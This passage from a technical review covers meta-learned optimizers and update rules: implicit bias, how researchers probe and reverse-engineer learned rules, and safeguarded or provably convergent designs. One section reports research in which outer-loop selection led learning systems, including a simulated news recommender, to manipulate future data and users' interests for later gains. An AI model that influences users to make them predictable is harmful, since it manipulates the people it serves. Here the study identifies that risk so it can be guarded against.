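Jackson and colleagues also kept the form and inputs of their new rule fixed and compared two ways of searching for it. One used evolution strategies and scored complete training runs. The other backpropagated through a limited number of agent updates, as the original LPG work had done. Backpropagation produced a rule that did not adapt to the length of the run. Its step sizes changed during training in much the same way whether the run was short or long, and it earned lower returns than the evolved rule at every length.

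Jackson and colleagues attribute the difference to the second search's short window. The two searches also estimated gradients differently, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of window length from that of the search method.

Even with complete runs, evolution strategies have an implicit bias, because they improve the average score of slightly altered versions of a rule. Suppose one rule reaches a loss of 1.0 but its altered versions average 3.0, while another reaches 1.1 and its altered versions average 1.2. The search will tend to favor the second rule.

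How the search combines results from different tasks also affects which rule it finds. When Jackson and colleagues compared two altered versions of a rule on a task, they recorded only which version did better, not by how much. This keeps tasks with large rewards from dominating, but it also means that small gains on many tasks can outweigh a severe failure on a few.

### Selection across many steps

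An outer objective that scores the end of a long run can favor updates that make performance worse at first. The time-aware version of LPG typically did worse partway through a long run than after the same number of steps in a shorter run, but it had earned a higher return by the end of the long run. Jackson and colleagues consider this desirable because early exploration leads to better final policies.

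Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied a case where the delayed benefit comes from changing the data. A recommendation system, for example, can improve its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable. A learner that minimizes only its current loss gains nothing from the second method. They tested whether adding an outer loop could lead the learner to use it anyway.

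The first test used two random targets that each averaged zero, so the best immediate prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for the first target removed the second target's randomness at the next step. If the second target had a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 for the first would add about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and reduce the next step's by 1.

In the second test, an agent repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Its reward depended on its current and previous actions:

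| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more immediate reward than cooperating, but an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The inner loop counted only the immediate reward, so the agent should have learned to defect.

With ordinary training, learners almost always chose the best immediate option in both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly changes the learners' settings. With large populations and short intervals, many learners gave up immediate performance for later gains, even though the performance measure hadn't changed.

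Krueger and colleagues identified two reasons why an outer loop can produce cooperation. An outer loop that scores several steps can reward an action's later benefits directly. When they replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that added up rewards over recent steps, cooperation appeared only if the sum covered more than one step. Population-based training produced cooperation even when it scored a single step, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and so tends to have a higher reward.

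This effect doesn't always require an outer loop. Without one, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from specially chosen starting conditions.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar articles and affected how often that type of user returned. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and less change when accuracy was low.

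Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they didn't benefit from their own earlier actions, nearly eliminated the effect in the two simple tests, but it didn't work in the recommender simulation.

These results show that an outer loop can change how a system improves its score, but they are only indirect evidence about learned rules. Every test Krueger and colleagues ran included a built-in opportunity to influence future data. Population-based training also copied the learners' weights, so it could select a manipulative recommender directly. In meta-training, each run starts with a new network and only the update rule carries over, so the rule would have to produce the behavior anew in each network.

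Most meta-training of learned optimizers can't select for such behavior, because the datasets are fixed and the network's outputs don't affect later examples. The risk is greater for rules meta-trained in reinforcement learning or on live user data, where the network's actions affect what it learns from next.

### Which preferences designers can choose

The examples differ in whether the outer objective measured the preference itself:

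| Preference | What the outer objective measured |
|---|---|
| Robustness to noisy images | Loss on noisy images |
| Flat minima | Training loss and curvature |
| Less confident predictions | Validation accuracy |
| Exploration that lasts longer in long runs | Final return |
| Step sizes that shrink too early | Loss after a short unroll |
| Influence over future data | Reward or prediction accuracy |

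Designers intended only the preferences in the first two rows. To instill a preference deliberately, they must be able to measure it during meta-training, and the rule must have inputs that let it act on the preference. Even then, a rule that shows the preference in meta-training may not show it on new tasks, as the mixed results with image corruptions suggest.

The preferences in the other rows arose because they improved the score. Researchers can sometimes anticipate such preferences by asking what would improve the score on the meta-training tasks, which is how Krueger and colleagues designed their tests.

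Preferences that don't affect the score are harder to anticipate. If two rules score equally well but favor different solutions, which one the search finds may depend on the search method or on chance. In the noise experiments, Metz and colleagues ran each search from three or four random starting points, and not every run converged. They kept the run with the best outer score, and choosing this way would not have revealed other differences between the runs. Designers can add a term to the outer objective for a difference they know about, but only if it shows up in tasks small enough for meta-training.

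## How researchers find out what a learned rule prefers

When Metz and colleagues published their 2020 optimizer, they warned that they had no good way to work out which biases it had learned, and that these might not suit a user's goals. Researchers have tried several methods, from running a rule on a problem with two weights to fitting a formula to its updates. Most of these methods describe how a rule moves the weights, but few show which of several equally good solutions it reaches.

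### Probing a rule with a simple loss

The simplest method is to run the rule on a loss whose best solutions are all known in advance. Metz and colleagues did this with ½(x − y)², which is lowest wherever x = y. The gradient is (x − y, y − x), so gradient descent lowers one weight by as much as it raises the other, and their sum stays the same. Starting from (3, 1), it therefore goes to (2, 2), the nearest solution.

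The learned optimizer's drift toward (0, 0) resembles the effect of ordinary weight decay. Suppose gradient descent uses a step size of 0.1, and a second version also shrinks both weights by 1% at each step:

| Steps | Gradient descent | With shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 10 | (2.11, 1.89) | (1.90, 1.71) |
| 100 | (2, 2) | (0.73, 0.73) |
| 300 | (2, 2) | (0.10, 0.10) |

In the second version, the difference between the weights falls by 21% per step and their sum by only 1%. The path therefore approaches the line x = y quickly and then follows it slowly to the origin.

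The probe doesn't show why the optimizer learned this pull. One plausible reason is that the outer objective was validation loss, and networks with smaller weights often do better on new data. But the meta-training tasks also included simple two-dimensional functions and quadratic bowls. If many of these had their minimum at the origin, the optimizer could have learned the pull from them alone.

The probe also can't show whether the pull is an implicit bias in the strict sense, meaning a preference only among perfect solutions, because (0, 0) has both the smallest weights and a perfect loss. The loss ½(x − y − 2)² would distinguish the two cases. Its solutions lie on a line that misses the origin, and the smallest of them is (1, −1). A rule with a strict implicit bias toward small weights would end there, while gradient descent with shrinking ends at about (0.95, −0.95), where the loss is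 slightly above zero.

Some evidence comes from a real network, a 14-layer image classifier that Metz and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with the optimizer. The optimizer performed about as well as tuned versions of Adam and momentum, but did not overfit later in training. A preference for small weights could explain this. However, the optimizer also received the validation loss as an input, so it could have responded to overfitting directly.

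### Opening up a small optimizer

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, looked inside the optimizer itself. They meta-trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks:

- random linear regression problems;
- the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with two weights and a curved valley;
- a network with 8,577 weights that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points;
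- an image network with 82,250 weights that classifies MNIST digits.

Each optimizer was a small recurrent network (one with a memory). A copy of it ran on every weight, with only that weight's gradient as input. On all four tasks, the learned optimizers reached a lower average training loss than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, which the researchers had tuned separately for each task.

The researchers first plotted the optimizer's update function. They held its memory fixed, fed in a range of gradients, and recorded the resulting change in the weight. For gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose steepness is the step size. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of large gradients, flattens the ends of the line. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous update, shifts the line up or down. RMSProp, which divides by a running measure of gradient size, makes the line shallower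 after large gradients.

The second tool shows how the memory changes over time. The researchers searched for fixed points, which are memory states that stay the same as long as the gradient is zero. Near a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly, and its memory splits into separate components that each follow

v ← β·v + α·g + constant

This is the formula for momentum, apart from the constant. The number β determines how long a gradient's influence lasts. If β is 0.9, for example, 35% of the influence remains after ten steps.

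With these tools, Maheswaranathan and colleagues identified several mechanisms:

- **Momentum** appeared on all four tasks. One or two memory components produced it on the first three, and several did on MNIST. At one stage of meta-training, a regression optimizer closely matched momentum with the best possible settings. Further meta-training then made it better than momentum.
- **Clipping** depended on the task. The regression optimizer rarely used the flat ends of its update function, while the Rosenbrock optimizer used them more.
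- **Step-size schedules** appeared clearly only on regression and MNIST. The memory kept changing even when the gradient was zero, which first raised the step size and then lowered it.
- **Step-size adaptation** lowered the step size after several large gradients in a row. The effect resembles RMSProp's, but the optimizer produced it in a new way, by moving its memory toward a different fixed point.

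Above a certain gradient size, the MNIST optimizer made smaller updates as gradients grew. This happened in optimizers meta-trained from several random starting points, and the researchers don't know what purpose it serves. The optimizer also took smaller steps for bias parameters than for other weights, and larger steps in later layers. The researchers caution that it might be responding to something else that differs between layers, such as gradient size.

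### From mechanisms to solutions

These mechanisms give clues about implicit bias, as the two-weight regression example shows. Suppose gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 clips each gradient entry to between −5 and 5. The first gradient, (−10, −5), becomes (−5, −5), so both weights rise by the same amount. The second becomes (−5, −3.5), and later gradients are too small to be clipped. The weights end at (1.86, 1.28), between gradient descent's solution of (2, 1) and sign descent's of (5/3, 5/3). With a threshold above 10, clipping would change nothing. The same mechanism can therefore affect the solution on one task but not another, depending on the size of the gradients.

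Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not test which solutions their optimizers reached, and they say they still lack a full picture of how the mechanisms work together. Their optimizers received only gradients, not the current weights, so they could not have learned to pull the weights toward zero.

This restriction also made the analysis feasible. When an optimizer has one input and its memory is frozen, a single curve describes its whole behavior, and the same curve applies to every weight with that memory state. By contrast, VeLO's per-weight network has many inputs, and a larger network changes that network's parameters at every step. In Celo2, orthogonalization makes each weight's update depend on the rest of its matrix. Researchers can still plot the effect of one input while holding the others fixed, but the plot would show only a small part of what the optimizer does.

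### Watching VeLO train

Researchers have mostly studied VeLO by recording what happens while it trains a network. Metz and colleagues used it to train two small networks several times each, with planned run lengths of 1,000 to 10,000 steps. Whatever the length, the loss dropped sharply just before the planned end. Comparing VeLO with another optimizer partway through a run is therefore a poor guide to their final solutions.

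Researchers recorded the step size VeLO used for each tensor in three small models: a simple image network, a convolutional one and a language model. Within a single model, step sizes differed between tensors by as much as a factor of a million. None of the hand-designed optimizers they examined produced this much variation. VeLO's steps also grew quickly at the start and then shrank gradually, although nobody had programmed a schedule.

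Such differences could affect which solution VeLO reaches, because a tensor that hardly moves stays near its random starting values, and the rest of the network has to fit the data with those values in place. But the step sizes alone don't show that this happens. VeLO scales each tensor's steps by its length, so a tensor with tiny weights can take tiny steps and still change a lot relative to its size.

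Metz and colleagues trained small language models on a fixed number of examples at increasing batch sizes, so larger batches meant fewer steps. VeLO could use batches up to ten times as large as Adam could before the final loss got worse. This advantage did not appear on language models with 100 million weights, which were much less like VeLO's meta-training tasks. A learned rule's behavior on small networks may therefore not hold on larger ones.

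Moudgil and colleagues tracked the size of the weights as VeLO, Celo2 and AdamW each trained an ImageNet classifier. The size changed in much the same way with Celo2 as with AdamW, which the researchers attribute to the fixed size of Celo2's updates. It changed in a more complicated way with VeLO, which they attribute to VeLO being meta-trained only on the final loss. All three classifiers began to overfit once test accuracy reached about 66%.

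It's difficult to infer a difference in implicit bias from these curves. Many modern networks rescale their internal signals, so doubling some of the weights doesn't change the output. Two networks with weights of very different sizes can therefore make the same predictions. The different losses the optimizers reached also complicate the comparison.

### Symmetries and noise in the updates

*Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2023) compared a learned optimizer's updates with those of SGD, Adam and Lion. The learned optimizer was an LSTM like the one from 2016, and it trained networks with one hidden layer of 20 units on MNIST.

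They focused on changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same. For example, a ReLU unit with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 2 computes the same function as one with weights of 2 and 1. Because such changes don't affect the loss, the gradient has no component in their direction. For a unit with input weight a and output weight b, this means that

a · (gradient for a) − b · (gradient for b) = 0

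When a = 1 and b = 2, a gradient proportional to (2, 1) satisfies the equation because 1·2 − 2·1 = 0, but an update of (1, 1), which sign descent might make, does not satisfy it.

The learned optimizer violated such constraints more than SGD and Adam did for most of training, especially at the start, when the loss was falling fastest. Lion's violations grew more gradually and eventually became larger. When the researchers added a penalty for violations to the outer objective, the resulting optimizers trained networks much more slowly. They conclude that the freedom to break these constraints matters for the optimizer's performance.

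That conclusion is uncertain because the measure of violation doubles when an update doubles in size, and the learned optimizer made its largest updates at the start. The penalty therefore also discouraged large steps, and smaller steps alone could have slowed training. Measuring the violation relative to the size of the update would separate these effects.

Sobotka and colleagues also studied how much the updates vary between small batches of data. The variation was smallest for SGD, followed by Adam and Lion, and largest for the learned optimizer. But extreme deviations were generally rarer in the learned optimizer's updates than in those of SGD or Adam. Earlier theory suggests that extreme deviations help training reach wide minima, which may generalize better. The researchers recommend checking for a lack of extreme deviations when networks trained by a learned optimizer generalize badly.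 Their own networks did not generalize badly, but they were trained on MNIST, which is an easy task.

### Finding the functions a learner generalizes easily

Another approach ignores the weights and examines the trained network's predictions. Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, search for functions that a learner can predict accurately after seeing only a few examples. The learner is the whole combination of architecture, starting weights and update rule. The search uses a second network, the labeller, and repeats these steps:

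1. The labeller assigns a number to each of a set of inputs.
2. The learner starts from new weights and trains on some of the labelled inputs, usually about 30.
3. The learner predicts the labels of the remaining inputs.
4. Backpropagation through the learner's training shows how to change the labeller so that the learner's errors shrink.

The easiest function gives every input the same label. To avoid it, Dorrell and colleagues penalize the labeller unless its labels are spread evenly between −1 and 1. They can then find a series of different functions by training more labellers, each penalized for resembling the earlier ones.

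One test of the method used kernel regression, which computes a fixed set of features from each input and then fits a linear model to them. For inputs on a sphere, theory predicts exactly which functions are easiest for the version tested. These are spherical harmonics, wave-like patterns on the sphere, and the most slowly varying ones are the easiest. The first labelling had 99% overlap with the slowest patterns. In a series of six functions, the first three had 96% overlap with the slowest group, and the next three had 91% overlap with the second slowest.

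The method also worked on learners for which no such theory exists. A spiking neural network favored slowly varying functions. When the learner was a convolutional network and the inputs were images of handwritten zeros and ones, the labeller separated the two digits with 99% accuracy without ever receiving the correct labels.

In the version of the method most relevant to learned rules, the labeller looks for a function that one learner generalizes well and another generalizes badly. If the two learners shared an architecture and starting weights but had different update rules, any such function would reveal a difference between the rules. In the two-weight model, for instance, suppose all inputs are positive and the correct output is proportional to their sum. Sign descent keeps the two weights equal, so it learns this function perfectly from a single example, which gradient descent usually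 doesn't do.

Dorrell and colleagues demonstrated this version on linear and kernel regression, and found a function on which kernel regression's error was about ten times smaller. They did not try it on learned optimizers, which would bring several difficulties:

- The search is hard to make reliable when the two learners are similar, as two update rules on the same network may well be.
- Every change to the labeller requires a new training run, and backpropagation through long runs is unstable. Dorrell and colleagues also tested a version that uses evolution instead of backpropagation, but it missed one of the three slowest patterns on the sphere.
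- The results depend on which inputs the researchers choose.
- A function of images or text can be very hard to describe. The digits were an exception because people already knew which categories to look for.

Listing the functions that a neural network learns easily also doesn't fully describe most networks. In kernel regression, the error on a combination of these functions follows from the errors on each one. This isn't generally true of neural networks, which might learn two functions easily but not their sum.

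### Turning an optimizer into a formula

If researchers could replace a learned optimizer with a short formula, they could analyze the formula instead. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, first meta-trained a neural optimizer in the usual way and recorded its inputs and outputs while it trained networks. An evolutionary search then looked for formulas that reproduced the outputs, using operations such as addition, square roots and exponentials. One result, for an LSTM optimizer that received the 20 most recent gradients, was

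change in w = 0.013 · e^(−0.835·asinh(t)) · [erfc(sinh(g) + M) − 1]

Here t is the step number, g is the current gradient, and M is a weighted sum of recent gradients, each passed through a function that limits its size. The exponential shrinks the steps over time, by a factor of about seven between steps 10 and 100. The expression in square brackets always lies between −1 and 1, so no gradient can move a weight by more than a fixed amount. The formula contains a step-size schedule, a form of momentum and clipping, much like the mechanisms that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found.

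To test the method, Zheng and colleagues applied it to optimizers with known formulas. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the updates that a formula explains. The method recovered gradient descent exactly, momentum with an R² of 0.97, and Adam with an R² of 0.89 and some spurious terms.

The formula for the best learned optimizer had an R² of 0.88 and trained networks almost as well as the original, with a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.08. Three other formulas had losses within 0.02 of those of the optimizers they replaced. Replacing another optimizer with its formula raised the loss from 0.19 to 0.33, though results varied widely between runs.

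A formula that closely fits a learned rule does not necessarily have the same implicit bias, as with the linear formula that failed to replace a plasticity rule. Suppose a rule runs gradient descent on the loss ½(x − y)² and also shrinks the weights by 1% per step, and a search replaces it with plain gradient descent. Over the first ten steps from (3, 1), the simpler formula has an R² of 0.97, but it ends at (2, 2), while the original rule goes to (0, 0). The shrinking is a small part of each early update, but it determines the final solution because it continues after the gradient has vanished.

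A better test would run the formula and the original optimizer on problems with many equally good solutions and check whether they reach the same ones. Zheng and colleagues compared only losses and accuracy. They also adjusted the best formula's coefficients on a large image classifier. The adjusted formula reached 95.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.31% for the best of 12 versions of SGD. The adjustment makes the formula more useful as an optimizer but less informative about the network it came from.

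### Comparing the finished networks

Researchers can also train the same network with two optimizers and compare the results. Many studies of hand-designed optimizers compare sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves upward around the final weights. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) found that Adam generally reached much sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum when both took about the same number of steps. But smaller step sizes led to sharper solutions with either optimizer, so a comparison that ignored training speed could have given the opposite result.

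Sharpness can also differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the loss on its only example is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs, but the sharpness is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) warns that this is a particular problem when the solutions come from different optimizers, so it also reports adaptive sharpness, which takes the size of the weights into account.

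The choice of sharpness measure can change which optimizer appears to find the flatter solution. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) compared SGD and Adam on a small CIFAR-10 network. At one point in training, when both had an accuracy of about 76%, Adam's solution was sharper than SGD's by an ordinary measure (1,157 compared with 781) but flatter by a measure that adjusts for how strongly each weight affects the predictions (about 235,000 compared with 363,000). These figures come from one run of each optimizer.

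The paper suggests that each optimizer favors solutions that are flat by its own measure. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) supports this for Adam by proving, in specific settings, that Adam reduces a different kind of sharpness than SGD does. For these optimizers, researchers can derive the appropriate measure from the update formula. VeLO has no such formula, so a difference in sharpness between networks trained by VeLO and Adam would be hard to interpret.

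### How far the measurements reach

Most of the direct evidence about learned optimizers comes from small networks:

| What researchers measured | Learned optimizer | Where they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Which of many perfect solutions it reaches | Metz and colleagues' 2020 optimizer | A loss with 2 weights |
| Momentum, clipping and other mechanisms | Recurrent optimizers that receive only gradients | Networks with up to 82,250 weights |
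| Broken symmetries and noise in updates | An LSTM optimizer | MNIST networks with about 16,000 weights |
| Step sizes for each tensor | VeLO | Small image and language models |
| Size of the weights during training | VeLO and Celo2 | An ImageNet classifier |

Only the measurement in the first row shows a preference among solutions that fit equally well. The earlier experiments on robustness to noise compared the predictions of trained networks, but they used small image classifiers and did not match the classifiers' training losses.

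Researchers could learn more by training two copies of a larger network, one with a learned optimizer and one with AdamW, from the same starting weights to the same training loss. They could then compare the two networks' predictions on unfamiliar inputs. They would need several runs with each optimizer, because two AdamW runs with different random batches also disagree on some inputs. The code for VeLO and Celo2 is public, so the main obstacle is the cost of the training runs. The results would still describe only the tasks tested.

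## Learned rules built to carry guarantees

Restricting a learned rule's form can give guarantees that cover untested tasks and hold whatever parameters meta-training produces, like the limit on Celo2's weights. Guarantees about training come in three kinds:

- **Convergence:** the weights settle down.
- **Low loss:** training reaches a good score.
- **Solution:** training reaches a particular one of the equally good solutions.

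A rule that never changes the weights converges at once without lowering the loss. Only a guarantee about the solution describes a rule's implicit bias, and most approaches don't provide one:

| Approach | What researchers can prove | Does this determine the solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Take a hand-designed step when the learned one fails a test | The lowest loss, on convex problems | Only if there is a single solution |
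| Search among reinforcement-learning rules that provably improve | The best possible return, under ideal conditions | No |
| Keep the update in the form of mirror descent | The lowest loss, on convex problems | Yes, in linear regression |
| Run the rule on sample tasks and bound its failure rate on similar ones | Convergence or low loss on most such tasks | Only for properties that researchers can check |

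### Falling back on a hand-designed step

Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, pair a learned rule with a hand-designed one, T. At each step the learned rule proposes new weights y, and the scheme accepts them if

‖y − T(y)‖ ≤ α·μ

T(y) is the point the hand-designed rule would move to from y, μ tracks the distance between y and T(y) at earlier steps, and α is a number below 1. If the proposal fails the test, T makes the step instead. When T is gradient descent, the distance is the step size times the length of the gradient at y, so the test checks that the gradient is shrinking. Good learned rules sometimes make things worse for a few steps, and μ can average over past steps to allow for this.

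Heaton and colleagues proved that the weights approach the set of solutions on convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one. In one test on data unlike the meta-training data, the learned rule diverged without the safeguard but converged with it. The safeguard activated only at steps 2, 7 and 12.

Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, use a simpler test. If y is the learned proposal and z is the hand-designed one, the scheme takes y only when

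loss(y) < loss(z)

In practice, each optimizer takes ten steps, and the scheme compares their average losses on ten new batches of data. The convergence theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upward in every direction.

Vítků and colleagues tested the scheme with an LSTM optimizer meta-trained on a small MNIST network, where the LSTM beat SGD for about 1,000 steps and then diverged. The guarded version kept the early speed and switched to SGD when the LSTM got worse. On convolutional networks, which the LSTM handled badly, the guarded version used SGD almost from the start.

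With Heaton and colleagues' test, the LSTM lost much of its early advantage, and training diverged on the convolutional networks. The loss comparison avoided both problems, but it requires running two optimizers, and Adam alone often did better in the long run. Ten batches were sometimes too few. On one simple dataset, guarded training began to diverge after 20,000 steps, and using more batches fixed this.

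Neither test controls which solution the learned rule reaches. In the two-weight regression example, gradient descent's first step leaves some error. A learned rule could instead propose (2.5, 0), (0, 5) or even (−100, 205). All three fit the training example exactly, so their loss and gradient are zero and they pass both tests.

The theorems don't cover this example because its loss is flat along an infinite line. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, and Heaton and colleagues' assumptions rule out such a line. Both papers point out that a small penalty on the size of the weights can restore their assumptions. With a penalty of 0.005·(w₁² + w₂²), the only minimum in the example is about (1.996, 0.998), so any learned rule that converges to the minimum ends there, whatever its implicit bias. A penalty doesn't always determine the solution for neural networks, whose losses can have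 many minima even with one.

A more recent scheme gives the learned part less influence. In *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods* (2026), a neural network only adjusts the first step size that the fallback procedure tries, and a separate check must confirm that the step lowers the loss enough. The convergence guarantee doesn't cover the code's optional emergency mode, which can accept steps without this check.

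### Searching among rules that provably improve

Instead of checking each step, researchers can search only among rules that already have a guarantee. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, did this for reinforcement learning, using a family of rules called Mirror Learning. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the current policy's average. Each rule in the family chooses the new policy that maximizes

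average advantage − average drift

The drift function is a penalty for moving away from the old policy. It has to meet two conditions:

1. It is never negative, and is zero if the policy doesn't change.
2. Its slope is also zero at that point.

Earlier work proved that any such rule never lowers the return and converges to the best possible return. The old policy scores zero, so the best new policy scores at least zero. Since the drift can't be negative, the new policy's average advantage can't be negative either. Without the second condition, the penalty could cancel out small improvements and leave the agent stuck.

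PPO belongs to this family. Lu and colleagues replaced its drift function with a small neural network whose inputs are computed from the advantage A and the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one. These inputs are all zero when r = 1, and the network has no constant terms. Its last operation subtracts a tiny number and replaces negative results with zero. The network therefore meets both conditions whatever its parameters are.

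The search began near PPO's drift function. Evolution strategies then adjusted the network to raise the agent's final return on one task, controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers plotted the resulting rule, LPO, and wrote a formula that reproduces its main features:

drift = max(0, (r − 1)·A − 2·tanh((r − 1)·A/2)) if A ≥ 0

drift = max(0, A·log r − 0.6·tanh(A·log r/0.6)) if A < 0

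For an action with A = 1, the push to raise its probability weakens gradually, to 94% of its initial strength at r = 1.5 and 42% at r = 3, whereas PPO removes the push entirely above a fixed ratio. For an action with A = −1, the formula lowers the probability until r is about 0.56 and raises it below that, so the agent keeps trying actions that currently look bad.

LPO and the formula both beat PPO on most of eight simulated robot tasks, and they also did better on simplified Atari games. So the restricted search still found improvements on a strong hand-designed rule. But a version that started from scratch instead of near PPO did much worse than LPO, even though it had the same theoretical guarantee.

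The theorem assumes exact advantages and an exact maximum at each update, while real agents estimate the advantages from samples and approximate the maximum with a few gradient steps. The theorem also doesn't determine which of several optimal policies the agent learns. PPO has the same guarantee as LPO, the rule found by the search, but LPO's policies stayed noticeably more random during training.

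### Mirror maps and the solutions they prefer

Mirror descent can provide a guarantee about the solution. It uses a convex function of the weights, ψ, called the potential. The gradient of the potential, ∇ψ, is the mirror map, and each update is

∇ψ(w(t+1)) = ∇ψ(w(t)) − η·gradient

If ψ is half the sum of the squared weights, this is ordinary gradient descent. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that when mirror descent converges to an exact fit in linear regression, it is the fit with the smallest Bregman divergence from the starting weights:

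D(w, w(0)) = ψ(w) − ψ(w(0)) − ∇ψ(w(0))·(w − w(0))

This measures how far ψ(w) lies above a straight-line extrapolation of ψ from the starting point. The result holds for any step sizes that lead to an exact fit, because ∇ψ(w) can move only within the span of the training inputs.

Suppose the outer loop learns two positive numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, in the potential

ψ(w) = w₁²/(2θ₁) + w₂²/(2θ₂)

The mirror map is then (w₁/θ₁, w₂/θ₂). In the two-weight regression example, every gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), so starting from zero, the mirror map is always a multiple of (2, 1) as well. The weights are therefore a multiple of (2θ₁, θ₂), and an exact fit requires

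final weights = 5/(4θ₁ + θ₂) · (2θ₁, θ₂)

Equal values of θ give gradient descent's solution, (2, 1). The solution is (5/3, 5/3) if θ₂ is twice θ₁, and (1.25, 2.5) if θ₂ is four times θ₁. For any θ, w₁ will be between 0 and 2.5, so the output on the new input (1, 3) will be between 2.5 and 15. An unrestricted learned rule could produce any output on that input.

Other potentials can favor different kinds of solution. The entropy potential, which sums w·log w − w over the weights, favors solutions with a few large weights when training starts near zero. Starting from (0.01, 0.01), training with this potential ends at about (2.42, 0.16), while gradient descent ends at about (2.00, 1.00).

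Researchers can also learn much more flexible potentials. *Data-Driven Mirror Descent with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2022) uses a neural network whose structure forces it to be convex, and *Meta-Learning with Versatile Loss Geometries for Fast Adaptation Using Mirror Descent* (2023) learns the mirror map, constrained to be strictly increasing. Mirror descent has to invert the map to recover the weights after each update. The 2022 paper proves convergence bounds that allow for an inexact map, but errors in the inverse could change which solution the rule reaches. Momentum can also change the solution. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the guarantee can still hold when momentum is applied to the mirrored values, but not when it is applied directly to the weights.

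The result for linear regression doesn't extend simply to neural networks. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) derives a counterpart of the max-margin theorems for mirror descent with very small steps. But *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression* (2024) finds that in extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, many potentials lead to the same implicit bias as gradient descent, because the weights hardly move. In such networks, learning the potential might not change the solution. Even where we know which solution a potential favors, we may not know how well that solution generalizes. Varma and Hassibi note that little is known about this for most potentials, even in linear models.

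*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data* (2024) describes mirror descent as mainly a theoretical tool, but learned mirror maps have improved some reinforcement-learning results. In *Learning mirror maps in policy mirror descent*, Alfano, Towers and colleagues (2024) used evolution strategies to find a map that beat the standard one in every grid world they tested. The theory guarantees a limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. Of the maps compared, the learned map had the weakest guarantee but performed best.

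*Beyond KL Divergence* (Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu, 2026) applied a similar idea to Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. It used a neural mirror map to define the penalty for moving away from the original model. On a set of programming problems, a randomly initialized map already gave most of the benefit. Meta-training the map took 180 training runs and raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, though it made results more consistent and answers shorter. The guarantee for linear regression doesn't apply here, because the map defines a penalty in the loss, not the weight update.

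### Bounds based on sample tasks

Statistical bounds don't require researchers to restrict the rule's form. Instead, researchers run the learned rule on a random sample of tasks and calculate how often it could fail on new tasks from the same distribution. Sucker and Ochs (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, introduced this approach for learned optimizers. With many sample tasks, one such bound is approximately

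failure rate on new tasks ≤ failure rate on sample tasks + (K + log(1/δ))/λ

K measures how far meta-training moved the probability distribution over the rule's parameters from one chosen beforehand. δ is the chance that the bound is wrong, and λ can be larger when there are more sample tasks. With K = 5, δ = 0.01 and λ = 200, a rule that fails on 5% of the sample tasks fails on at most about 10% of new ones.

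This approach can accept rare failures in exchange for speed. *A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms* (Ochs and Sucker, 2024) gives an example in which 99% of tasks have a gently curved loss and 1% have a much steeper one. If the curvatures are 1 and 100, a step size of 1 solves the gentle tasks in a single step but diverges on the steep ones. The best step size for the worst case is about 0.02, which works on every task but removes only about 2% of the error per step on the gentle ones. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Sucker, Fadili and Ochs, 2024) builds this trade-off between speed and the probability of convergence into meta-training.

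Convergence is hard to measure directly because it concerns what happens after infinitely many steps. Sucker and Ochs (2024), in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, instead check conditions that together imply convergence for a broad class of losses:

- Each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the step's squared length.
- The gradient after each step is at most a fixed multiple of the step's length.
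- The weights stay within some finite range.

They then bound how often a learned rule will meet these conditions on new tasks. They argue that fallback schemes make learned rules perform more like hand-designed ones, so they leave their rules unrestricted. On quadratic problems with 200 variables, the bound guaranteed convergence on about 75% of tasks, and the rule converged more often than that. For training networks with 351 weights, the bound guaranteed convergence on about 92% of tasks, and the rule lowered the loss faster than a tuned Adam.

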